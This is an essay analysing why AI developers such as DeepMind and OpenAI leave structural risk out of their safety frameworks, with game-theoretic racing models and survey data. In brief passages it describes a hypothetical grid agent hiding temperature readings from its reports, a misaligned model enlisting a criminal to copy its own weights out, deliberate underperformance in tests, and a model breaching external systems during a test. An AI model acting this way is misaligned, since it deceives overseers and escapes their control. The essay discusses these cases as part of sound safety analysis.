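# Why AI developers leave structural risk out of their technical safety work, and whether they should

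## What structural risk means

Structural risk from artificial intelligence is the risk of harm that arises from incentives, institutions and interactions among many actors, and that fixing one person or one AI system would not have prevented. If a chatbot tells a terrorist how to make a poison, there is a culprit, and if a self-driving car fails to see a cyclist, the car is faulty. A structural harm can occur even when everyone acts sensibly given what everyone else is doing and every machine works as its makers designed it.

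In April 2025, a team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), its technical plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and its plan deals with the first two. It leaves out mistakes, which the team expects ordinary safety engineering to catch, and structural risks, which the team thinks often need new norms or institutions.

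### Accidents, misuse and what they miss

The idea is older than DeepMind's plan. In the late 2010s, people who worked on AI policy mostly sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that someone used AI to do harm, such as by faking a video or automating a phishing campaign. An accident meant that a system behaved in ways its makers had not intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories left out a great deal. Both focus attention on the last step before the harm, where a person abused the tool or the machine failed, and so on remedies for that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment. The chain of causes is often much longer, and there are more points at which to intervene.

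Their illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. On one reading, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

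Social scientists distinguish agency, what particular people do, from structure, the environment and incentives in which they do it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated the two with a thought experiment in which one agent changes, such as a criminal becoming less malicious or an engineer more careful. If the change would make harm much less likely, the accident and misuse perspectives are adequate, but they argued that in many situations it would make little difference. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow off, since many skiers could set it off and stopping one would not change the slope.

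AI and the structure around it influence each other. For example, AI can change the structure by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI makes it much easier to sift sensor data and track submarines and mobile missiles, a state may doubt that its weapons would survive, and in a crisis even a purely defensive state would feel pressure to strike first. The resulting war might not involve AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this scenario illustrative and did not claim that it was likely. They saw similar mechanisms in worries that AI will favor very large companies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, or reduce privacy by making personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

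The structure can also shape the AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Regulation or liability law might have saved the pedestrian by holding rivals to the same rules, whereas better vision software would not have. Such rules are harder to impose on countries, since no authority stands above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only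 if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage.

The Uber death was partly an accident and partly a structural harm, according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy. The post treats structure mainly as a way to look at any risk, and only loosely as a category of risks. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help compared with doing something else. A reader objected even to the partial label "accident", arguing that engineers who disable a brake have made a decision. The reply conceded the point and instead attributed failures to malice, incompetence or bad incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

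Allan Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 plan, which treats structural risk as a category rather than a perspective. The change matters because a company can declare a category out of scope much more easily than a perspective. Even after someone classifies an incident as misuse or a mistake, the incentives behind it are still there.

### Four areas and one power line

Shah and colleagues group dangers into four areas by the kind of remedy each needs, looking mainly at who, if anyone, has bad intent. An example involving one power line can illustrate all four.

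Suppose an AI agent runs part of an electricity grid. It does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. This is DeepMind's example of a *mistake*, in which the AI causes harm without knowing it. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, DeepMind's public announcement (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses the older word "accidents". The remedies are a more capable or better informed agent, a gradual rollout, or a separate system, called a "shield", that verifies each action before it takes effect.

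If a hacker gets into the control room and orders the same agent to overload the same line, the power cut is identical, but it counts as *misuse* because a user caused it on purpose and against the developer's intent. The developer can defend against this by training the agent to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and restricting who can give it orders.

Or suppose that nobody gives such an order, but the developer has rewarded the agent for low running costs, and the agent has learned to run the line too hot and keep the temperature readings out of its reports. This is *misalignment*, in which the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any reason for the output that one could in principle predict from the system or its training, even a bias that the model could not put into words. If the reason lies only in the outside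 world, as with a worn line that nobody told the agent about, the harm is a mistake.

A *structural* version of this example concerns the companies rather than the agent. Several utilities use AI agents to run their networks. One cuts its costs by dismissing some of the engineers who check the agents' decisions, and its rivals do the same to keep up. Each utility expects the agents to be right nearly every time, and each is correct. After some years, the engineers who understood the network have retired or found other work, and hardly anyone has trained to replace them. No utility can tell a good switching plan from a bad one any more, so nobody catches the bad plan that burns out the line.

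If one utility had kept its engineers, it would have paid more than its rivals, perhaps lost business to them, and still shared a grid with networks that nobody could check. A safer agent at one company would have protected only that company's lines. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each actor does better by making one choice, but all would be better off if everyone made another. A staffing rule that bound every utility would solve it, but no single utility can write one.

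The pressure in this story is familiar in the industry. Lave and colleagues (2007) noted in *The Aging Workforce* that restructuring had forced many electricity companies to cut costs well beyond eliminating waste. They were writing about costs in general, long before AI agents, so their remark supports the first half of the story, that competition makes companies cut too deeply, but is little evidence for the second.

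### Two definitions that do not quite match

Shah and colleagues define structural risk twice. Their extended abstract uses a counterfactual test similar to the 2019 thought experiment. Under this test, a harm is structural if it comes from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

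Section 4.4 of DeepMind's paper defines structural harms by intent and time. No human or AI intends them, and their cause stretches over so long a period that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it. The lack of intent separates them from misuse and misalignment, and the slowness separates them from mistakes, which the paper limits to sequences of outputs so short that the surrounding society stays roughly constant while they happen.

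The utilities meet both definitions, but car chargers are harder to classify. In the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), British officials worried that after a power cut many chargers might switch on at once and destabilize the grid with a sudden jump in demand. So each new home or workplace charger in Great Britain must by default pick a random delay of up to ten minutes before it switches. A delay on one charger would not prevent the surge, and the department declined to exempt small manufacturers partly because grid stability required the whole market to comply. The surge is therefore a structural risk by the counterfactual test, but it takes only moments, which leaves no time to counteract it once it has begun.

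One can save the intent-and-time definition by measuring from an earlier point. The chargers took years to install, and the officials did act in time. But nearly every sudden disaster has a slow history like this, so the definition then depends on how far back one looks and no longer separates structural risks from mistakes very well.

Harms involving many actors can happen quickly. PJM, a large US grid operator, recorded about 1,500 megawatts of demand dropping off its network at once on July 10, 2024, and again on February 17, 2025. After a later, larger drop, the chair of its operating committee complained that data centers were disconnecting too readily, in response to a fault that the grid's protective equipment had cleared normally. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, so the damage was small. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, warns grid planners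 about the same behavior in data centers and cryptocurrency mines in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

None of this equipment needs AI to behave as it does, but AI agents could produce the same pattern. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how this could happen in an electricity market. A favorable weather forecast prompts several trading agents to buy, and the price rises slightly. Other agents, which follow price movements, buy as well. The trade press reports the rise, and software that trades on news sentiment buys in response. The price no longer reflects the cost of generating power, and eventually a shock makes it crash. This scenario is hypothetical, though the paper cites the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and evidence of herding in energy markets during extreme oil price swings and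 crises such as COVID-19. The paper counts both sudden collapse and slow erosion as systemic risks, whereas DeepMind's intent-and-time definition would require separating them.

### What DeepMind files under the heading

The list of examples in section 4.4 is wide, and Shah and colleagues say that the items may or may not count as *severe harm*, their term for an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They sort them by scale:

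- For individuals, AI companions and AI-made entertainment may draw people away from more genuine relationships and pursuits. People may lose a sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, and may no longer know what information to trust.
- For societies, AI may take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity has gradually lost control, a process that other researchers call gradual disempowerment. Misinformation and inequality may make democracies harder to run. Surveillance may make a dictatorship permanent. If everyone consults the same assistant on moral questions, present values may become locked in. And if AI systems turn out to be conscious, people will have to decide how to treat them.
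- For the world as a whole, AI may make deniable attacks easier and so upset the balance between attack and defense.

Several of these fit one definition but not the other. If everyone relies on one assistant, the values it spreads may become fixed slowly and without anyone intending it, as section 4.4 requires. But one company could change that assistant, so the harm looks less structural by the counterfactual test. A dictator who uses AI to watch a population does so intentionally, so this case doesn't meet section 4.4's requirement. If the dictator's own government built the system, it isn't misuse as DeepMind defines it either, because nobody has gone against the developer's intent.

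The word "incident" in the definition of severe harm causes a further difficulty because it covers a blackout but not gradual harm. A society that slowly hands its decisions to machines may end up far worse off than it would after a blackout, without any single incident.

DeepMind's narrow definition of misalignment also puts more harms in the structural category. Some researchers use "alignment" for the whole problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people with different interests, which they call multi-multi alignment. Shah and colleagues note that they would classify most harms from failures of multi-multi alignment as structural risks.

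The plan acknowledges that its four areas of risk are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Its example of a mixture is a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, out of the company. For such cases it mainly proposes combining the remedies for each area involved, which works here because the plan contains defenses against both misaligned models and criminals. This works less well for the burnt-out power line. The immediate cause of that failure was a mistake, and the longer-term cause was competition between utilities over the preceding decade, but the plan sets aside both mistakes and structural risk. It helps with structural risk only indirectly, since better methods of training models to a chosen target would also help a government hold models to a rule, even a loosely worded one.

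## What developers' safety documents leave out and how they word it

DeepMind's team left out mistakes because it thinks they are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and it left out structural risks because they are much harder for a developer to address. The words "out of scope" cover both cases, and a company could also use them for risks it did not care about.

A developer makes a *scope limitation* when it leaves a problem out of one document or one team's work but accepts that the problem matters and that someone must handle it. It *dismisses* a problem when it treats it as unimportant or as nobody's job. Readers can tell the two apart by checking whether the developer calls the problem serious, says who should handle it, supports work on it elsewhere and returns to it later. The first two are enough for a scope limitation, but they take only a sentence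 or two to write, and the last two show whether the developer meant them.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) did well to be open about what they left out of the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments launched after a 2023 summit. They limited the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They pointed to a United Nations scientific panel as one place for the broader concerns.

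### DeepMind's reasons

Shah and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out structural risks. The category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it often needs "a bespoke approach". The remedies also often require "new norms or institutions to shape powerful dynamics in the world", which a developer cannot easily create.

The need for bespoke approaches mainly affects how to organize a paper. The team groups dangers by the remedies they share, so a group without shared remedies doesn't work well as a chapter. But this need is a weak reason for companies not to work on such risks, since a company could pick one and work on it. The need for new institutions is a stronger reason, because it rests on the collective-action argument that no single firm can fix these problems.

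The team does treat the wider problem as serious. It describes technical solutions as only half of the picture, with governance as the other half, and wants developers to agree on standards so that competition does not cause a race to the bottom on safety. Such a race is a structural risk, so the team sees at least one of the risks it excludes as a threat to its own plan.

It is vaguer about who should act on structural risks. It mentions governance, norms and institutions, but if the institutions have to be new, nobody can take over the work yet. It defers goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to "future work", but does not do the same for structural risks. Mistakes are also out of scope, yet it lists four remedies for them, while for structural risks it offers one example of how alignment research might help regulators.

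DeepMind's later documents also leave out structural risk. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its Frontier Safety Framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow, that September. According to Bengio and colleagues, version 3.0 covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a new kind of capability level in some of these domains. Both versions concern what a model can do, not what happens when many companies and people use it. Other DeepMind researchers do study AI's effects on society, so the company has limited the framework's scope without ignoring the subject.

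### A taxonomy of fault

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the four areas "a taxonomy of fault" in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025). In his reading, misuse is the user's fault, misalignment is the AI doing wrong on purpose, a mistake is the AI doing wrong by accident, and structural risks are never exactly anyone's fault. He warned that fault is a poor guide to preventing harm, especially in situations unlike any people have faced before.

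He still defended Google's narrow remit, arguing that Google can identify some problems it cannot solve and that it "doesn't get to Do Governance". He thought Google was right to lay out the entire problem and say which parts it was working on. But he wrote that even if Google solved misuse and misalignment, humanity would still be on track to lose, though in a much better position.

Mowshowitz was less forgiving about long-term technical research, which the DeepMind team also left largely to others. He argued that Google need not do everything, but that someone has to do the work it leaves out. He saw academia as too slow and too short of resources, and safety charities as having limited capacity. He was writing about subjects such as the theory of agents, but his argument applies at least as well to structural risk, and a company that leaves a problem to others should check that someone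 else can take it on.

Mowshowitz also thought DeepMind's categories missed the case where one person lets an AI make more and more of their decisions, gradually loses the ability to run their own life and ends up worse off. The user had no bad intent, the AI did what the user wanted and no single piece of advice was wrong. He called this the Whispering Earring problem, after a short story about an earring that advises its wearer, and described it as the gradual disempowerment of a single person. DeepMind classes gradual disempowerment as a structural risk. Mowshowitz agreed with that for a whole society, but thought it didn't cover the individual case, even if the same thing happened to millions of people separately.

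DeepMind's own counterfactual test supports him, because changing one person or one system might be enough to prevent the harm. The user could stop deferring to the assistant, or the developer could build one that hands some decisions back. So the exclusion of structural risks covers this case even though the reason for it, that a developer can hardly address such risks, does not apply.

### OpenAI's five criteria

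OpenAI has a broad list of dangers and a much narrower one. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the broad list, which covers human misuse, misaligned AI and "societal disruption". Societal disruption includes growing inequality and social tension, shifts in a society's dominant values, and authoritarian states pulling ahead of democratic ones. OpenAI writes that societies will have to decide democratically about the trade-offs, and that many solutions will need coordination and shared responsibility. It also says that it funds research on democratic input into the design of AI systems, which is at least a small contribution to the work it asks of others.

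The narrow list is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety framework. It commits OpenAI to testing models for certain capabilities and to withholding a model that crosses a threshold until the safeguards are good enough. A capability gets this treatment, which OpenAI calls tracking, only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: one can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
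- *Measurable*: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new*: people could not already cause the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

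Three areas pass: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The last criterion excludes most slow harms. Suppose that over ten years AI replaces a large share of office workers, who lose hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This harm is plausible and severe, but it fails the criterion because it is gradual and governments have feasible remedies, such as retraining workers or taxing the gains and sharing them, even if they use those remedies badly.

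The reasoning behind this is sensible, because a company most needs to prepare in advance for harms that leave no time to react. DeepMind's team similarly argues that developers can handle many risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then fixing them, but that severe harms call for precaution. Fixing problems as they appear works for slow harms only if somebody is watching for them and has the power to act.

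Because OpenAI's fifth criterion says "or", a slow harm would meet it if nobody could reverse the harm. The gradual loss of human influence might qualify, since people may have no feasible way to regain that influence. However, the loss would also have to be measurable, and no test of a single model measures how much decision-making a society has handed over to AI. It could also fail the severity criterion, because a country could lose its democracy without thousands of deaths or any fall in output. Even without the fifth criterion, the other four would exclude much of what DeepMind calls structural risk.

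The framework includes competition between developers as a reason to change the safeguards. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, to avoid a race to the bottom. These are real limits, but OpenAI does not track the risk of a race as a danger in itself.

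### How persuasion left the framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion. Its highest threshold, "Critical", described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in version 2, published on April 15, 2025. It explained that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed.

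*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, lists three substitutes for the work: its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a body that develops ways to show where digital content came from, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. This is a better answer than DeepMind gave on supporting work elsewhere.

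The move still ended OpenAI's obligation, under a tracked category, to measure how persuasive a model is and hold it back if it exceeds the risk threshold. Under a rule against manipulating people's political views, an investigation starts only after someone has misused the model.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that persuasion calls for a response from society, but thought this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He also gave the argument to o3, an OpenAI model, whose response recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

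The chatbot's suggestion is a good one, although its opinion is weak evidence. OpenAI's research categories are for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, such as nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests. Failing the criteria therefore explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it also left persuasion off the research list. A company can include a problem that has a social side, as DeepMind did when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

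The framework has changed little in this respect since. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a companion document to show how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model got into external systems during a test. That was a security failure, so there is no particular reason to expect the revision to deal with slow harms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, from September, still applied the Preparedness Framework.

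OpenAI has taken up societal disruption again, but in its policy work. According to a blog post, *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*, the company published a 13-page paper in April 2026 that proposed robot taxes, public wealth funds and a shorter workweek. The blogger thought the paper was partly forward-thinking and partly advocacy presented as analysis. OpenAI has also promised to push for international standards on when AI development should slow down or stop.

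By the four questions, this is a scope limitation, and a more active one than DeepMind's. But OpenAI covers slow harms in a policy paper, which recommends actions to others and places no obligation on the company, while its framework can stop it from releasing a model.

### Problems that technology cannot solve alone

A similar exclusion appears outside the industry. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Ashoka University and the EkStep Foundation, proposes a framework for AI safety in India. It is unrelated to OpenAI's Astra models. The framework counts something as an AI safety risk if releasing a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. Caste bias in a lending model counts because the developers could retrain the model. Malicious deepfakes also count because the developers could have built in better safeguards.

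The framework sets aside job disruption, digital addiction and cognitive atrophy (the weakening of people's mental abilities) on the grounds that they "cannot be solved through technical iteration alone". Yet Aggarwal and colleagues count these problems among the most existential threats that AI poses, though they do not say in this passage who should address them. No developer's wording is as emphatic about the seriousness of what it leaves out.

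Under the rule, a harm is a safety risk if a new version could *mitigate* it, but the exclusion covers harms that new versions could not *solve* alone. A less compulsive version of an app would presumably reduce digital addiction, for example, so addiction is a safety risk under the rule. Job losses are harder to reduce by changing a model, so leaving them out makes more sense.

The companies' wording has the same weakness. OpenAI moved persuasion partly because persuasion needs solutions from society, and DeepMind's team set structural risks aside because they often need new institutions. But the DeepMind team also says that technical work on severe harm needs good governance to complement it, and it still keeps misuse and misalignment in scope. Technical work can help with a risk even when it isn't enough to solve it. To justify excluding a risk, a developer would have to argue that its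 own work would contribute too little to be worth doing.

### What the rest of the industry covers

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues list the risks covered by the frameworks of 12 developers, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons, nearly all list cyberattacks, and half list AI that automates AI research. The listed risks closest to society-wide harms are discrimination, which Nvidia and Cohere include, and manipulation, which DeepMind, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 include. None lists unemployment, concentration of power or people's growing dependence on AI. The report itself, however, treats "systemic risks" as one of its three main groups, with chapters on labor markets and human autonomy.

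Developers leave out more than structural risks. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks also give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. Those harms have obvious culprits. This suggests that developers mostly select for sudden, very large harms that they can link to a capability and test for, which excludes structural risks along with much else. That makes it less likely that developers are deliberately dismissing structural risks.

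### What experts think developers should handle

The omission would matter less if experts considered structural risks minor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

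For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy or privacy. They made one set of estimates assuming no new safeguards and another assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective steps.

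| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |

The two structural risks in the table are close to the dangers developers do track. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the exact order means little. With practical safeguards, inequality and unemployment also stayed at 11%.

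The percentages may be unreliable. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and 80 of them claimed expertise in concentration of power. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than skilled forecasters do. These biases probably affect all the risks, so comparisons between risks are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The survey also counted authoritarian lock-in as a catastrophe, though it could fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage.

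The experts also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how responsible different actors are for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings seem to support including structural risks in developers' safety work, but they don't show whether developers are able to fix these problems. The study's definition of responsibility combined three things: whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether it contributes to the harm. The experts gave one rating for all three, so a developer could score highly on a competitive race because it is taking part, even if it has no power to end the race.

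Saeri and colleagues draw a line much like DeepMind's. They argue that several risks persist because of market structure, such as large companies' advantage in buying computing power, and that safeguards in a model cannot resolve this. In their view, such problems belong to competition policy, labor protection and other governance, not to developers' safety teams. But developers also set prices, design products and lobby governments, so the study supports leaving structural risks out of a *technical* plan more than it supports leaving them out of a company's responsibilities. The researchers also fear that competition could weaken both of the groups with the most responsibility, by making developers less careful and tempting them to press governments for weaker rules.

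### What large companies admit to

The same research group then checked what companies say in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from each company. The researchers used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and people checked the results.

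Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one risk. Discrimination was the most common, at 41%. Only 3% mentioned inequality and unemployment, and none mentioned concentration of power or competitive races. How severe experts considered a risk had no clear relationship to how many companies acknowledged it.

Thirteen of the 100 publicly listed companies in the sample develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, even though several employ researchers who work on it. Omitting a risk is therefore weak evidence that a company dismisses it. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because they are not publicly listed.

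The researchers counted Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a general-purpose developer. Their finding that none of the largest 100 companies acknowledged competitive races therefore seems inconsistent with the DeepMind team's warning about a race to the bottom. The most likely explanation is that the researchers searched for corporate reports and statements about AI governance, and did not pick up a 145-page technical paper. An investor who read only those corporate documents would not learn about a risk that the company's own scientists had already described in print.

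## The case that no single developer can fix structural risk

The DeepMind team's stronger reason for leaving out structural risks is that addressing them requires new norms or institutions. This reason depends on an argument about competition. If many companies are rushing to release models faster than anyone can test them, and one company holds back, its customers will go to a rival. The world ends up with about as much hastily released AI as before, while the cautious company has less money, fewer researchers and less influence over the others. It may also have given up its place to a worse company. As with the utilities and their engineers, a remedy has to bind every company that could fill the gap.

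Shah and colleagues accept this for racing in particular. If an incautious developer races ahead, they write, restraint from other developers "may not accomplish very much". Others go further and treat the argument as a reason for a careful company to stay in the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post, gave the example of a company that thinks powerful AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, and only a 60% chance if a rival does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But every company in the race can believe this about itself, and they can't all be right.

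### Two developers who would both rather be careful

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 20 points of profit. Each can be cautious and take the time to test its models properly, or it can race. If both do the same thing, they get 10 points each. If only one races, it gets 16 points and the other gets 4. Each firm that races also adds a 10% chance of a disaster, which would cost each firm 20 points no matter who caused it. The expected loss is therefore 2 points each if one firm races and 4 points each if both do.

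| Firm A's expected points | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 10 | 2 |
| **A races** | 14 | 6 |

If B is cautious, A does better by racing (14 points against 10). If B races, A still does better by racing (6 against 2). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 6 points each, with a 20% chance of disaster. Both would prefer mutual caution, which gives them 10 points each and no chance of disaster. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a more conscientious chief executive took over A and chose caution, A would drop from 6 points to 2 and B would still race.

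A binding rule can fix this. If a regulator fines each firm 5 points for racing, a racing firm gets 9 points against a cautious rival and 1 against a racing one, so caution is better in both cases. Any fine above 4 points would be enough. But the rule has to cover both firms. If it covers only A, A is cautious, B races, and A gets 2 points, fewer than it would get with no rule.

A believable promise can also work if the firms expect to compete for many rounds. A tells B that it will be cautious as long as B is, but that if B ever races, A will race in every later round. Cheating gains B 4 points now and loses it 4 in every later round, so the promise holds if each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another. B must also expect A to notice. If cheating stays hidden for one extra round, the chance of another round must be at least about 71%, which is why tools for verifying what a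 developer is doing matter. The promise fails if either firm thinks the next model will decide the race permanently, because there would be no later round in which to punish cheating. Companies that expect AI to start building better AI have some reason to think the next model could be decisive.

The third fix is to increase the firms' losses from a disaster. In this game, each firm would have to lose more than 60 points, three times the original figure, before caution became the better choice. Liability law increases those losses by making firms pay for harm to outsiders, which the table ignores, but its effect is limited because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. The firms would also stop racing, without any regulator, if both came to think that each racer adds more than a 30% chance of disaster.

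### When trust helps

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that AI companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another to cooperate, gain more from mutual cooperation, and lose more from mutual racing. Cooperation is also more likely if a company that cooperates alone loses little and a company that exploits a cautious rival gains little.

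Trust makes no difference in the game above, because racing scores higher even against a rival that is certain to be cautious. It starts to matter when the gain from exploiting a cautious rival shrinks. Suppose customers leave a firm that cuts corners, so that racing against a cautious rival scores 9 points instead of 14. Each firm now does best by matching the other. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, and A should be cautious only if it is at least 80% sure that B will be. If being cautious alone also scored 5 points instead of 2, 50% would be enough.

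One company can influence some of these conditions, which weakens the argument somewhat. The 2019 paper recommended that companies work together on safety research, which makes it easier for all of them to be cautious, and open more of their work to outside oversight, which gives rivals a reason to trust them.

### A race with a leader

The two firms above are equally good at building AI, but in real races some developers are ahead of others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models this difference. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI doesn't cause a disaster for everyone. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each other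 team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can catch up by lowering its own safety to *s* − *d*. Winning that way gives the follower an expected payoff of *s* − *d*, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore picks the highest *s* at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking. This is *s* = *d*/*e*, or perfect safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4, and if it falls to 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe.

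Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about capabilities. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 and enmity is total, two teams that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, and four such teams each choose 0.25. Two teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own choose an average of about 0.33, because they cut safety most when they can see that the race is close.

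The model supports most of the argument, since a team that tries to make a close race safe by being careful will lose to a less careful one. But a team with a big enough lead can be careful on its own and still win. The model also assumes that the race ends with one winner. That may fit a race to superintelligence, but it describes job losses and people's dependence on chatbots poorly, because many companies sell AI at once and none of them wins.

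### Six weeks

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down. The signers included Shane Legg and Anca Dragan, who both co-wrote DeepMind's 2025 plan.

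Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sorted the remedies by how many parties each one needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which it could do by itself. Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, in some cases with government support. The last step he described was coordination with authoritarian governments.

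On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had also held back on its own, delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model, Anthropic was giving up part of a small lead.

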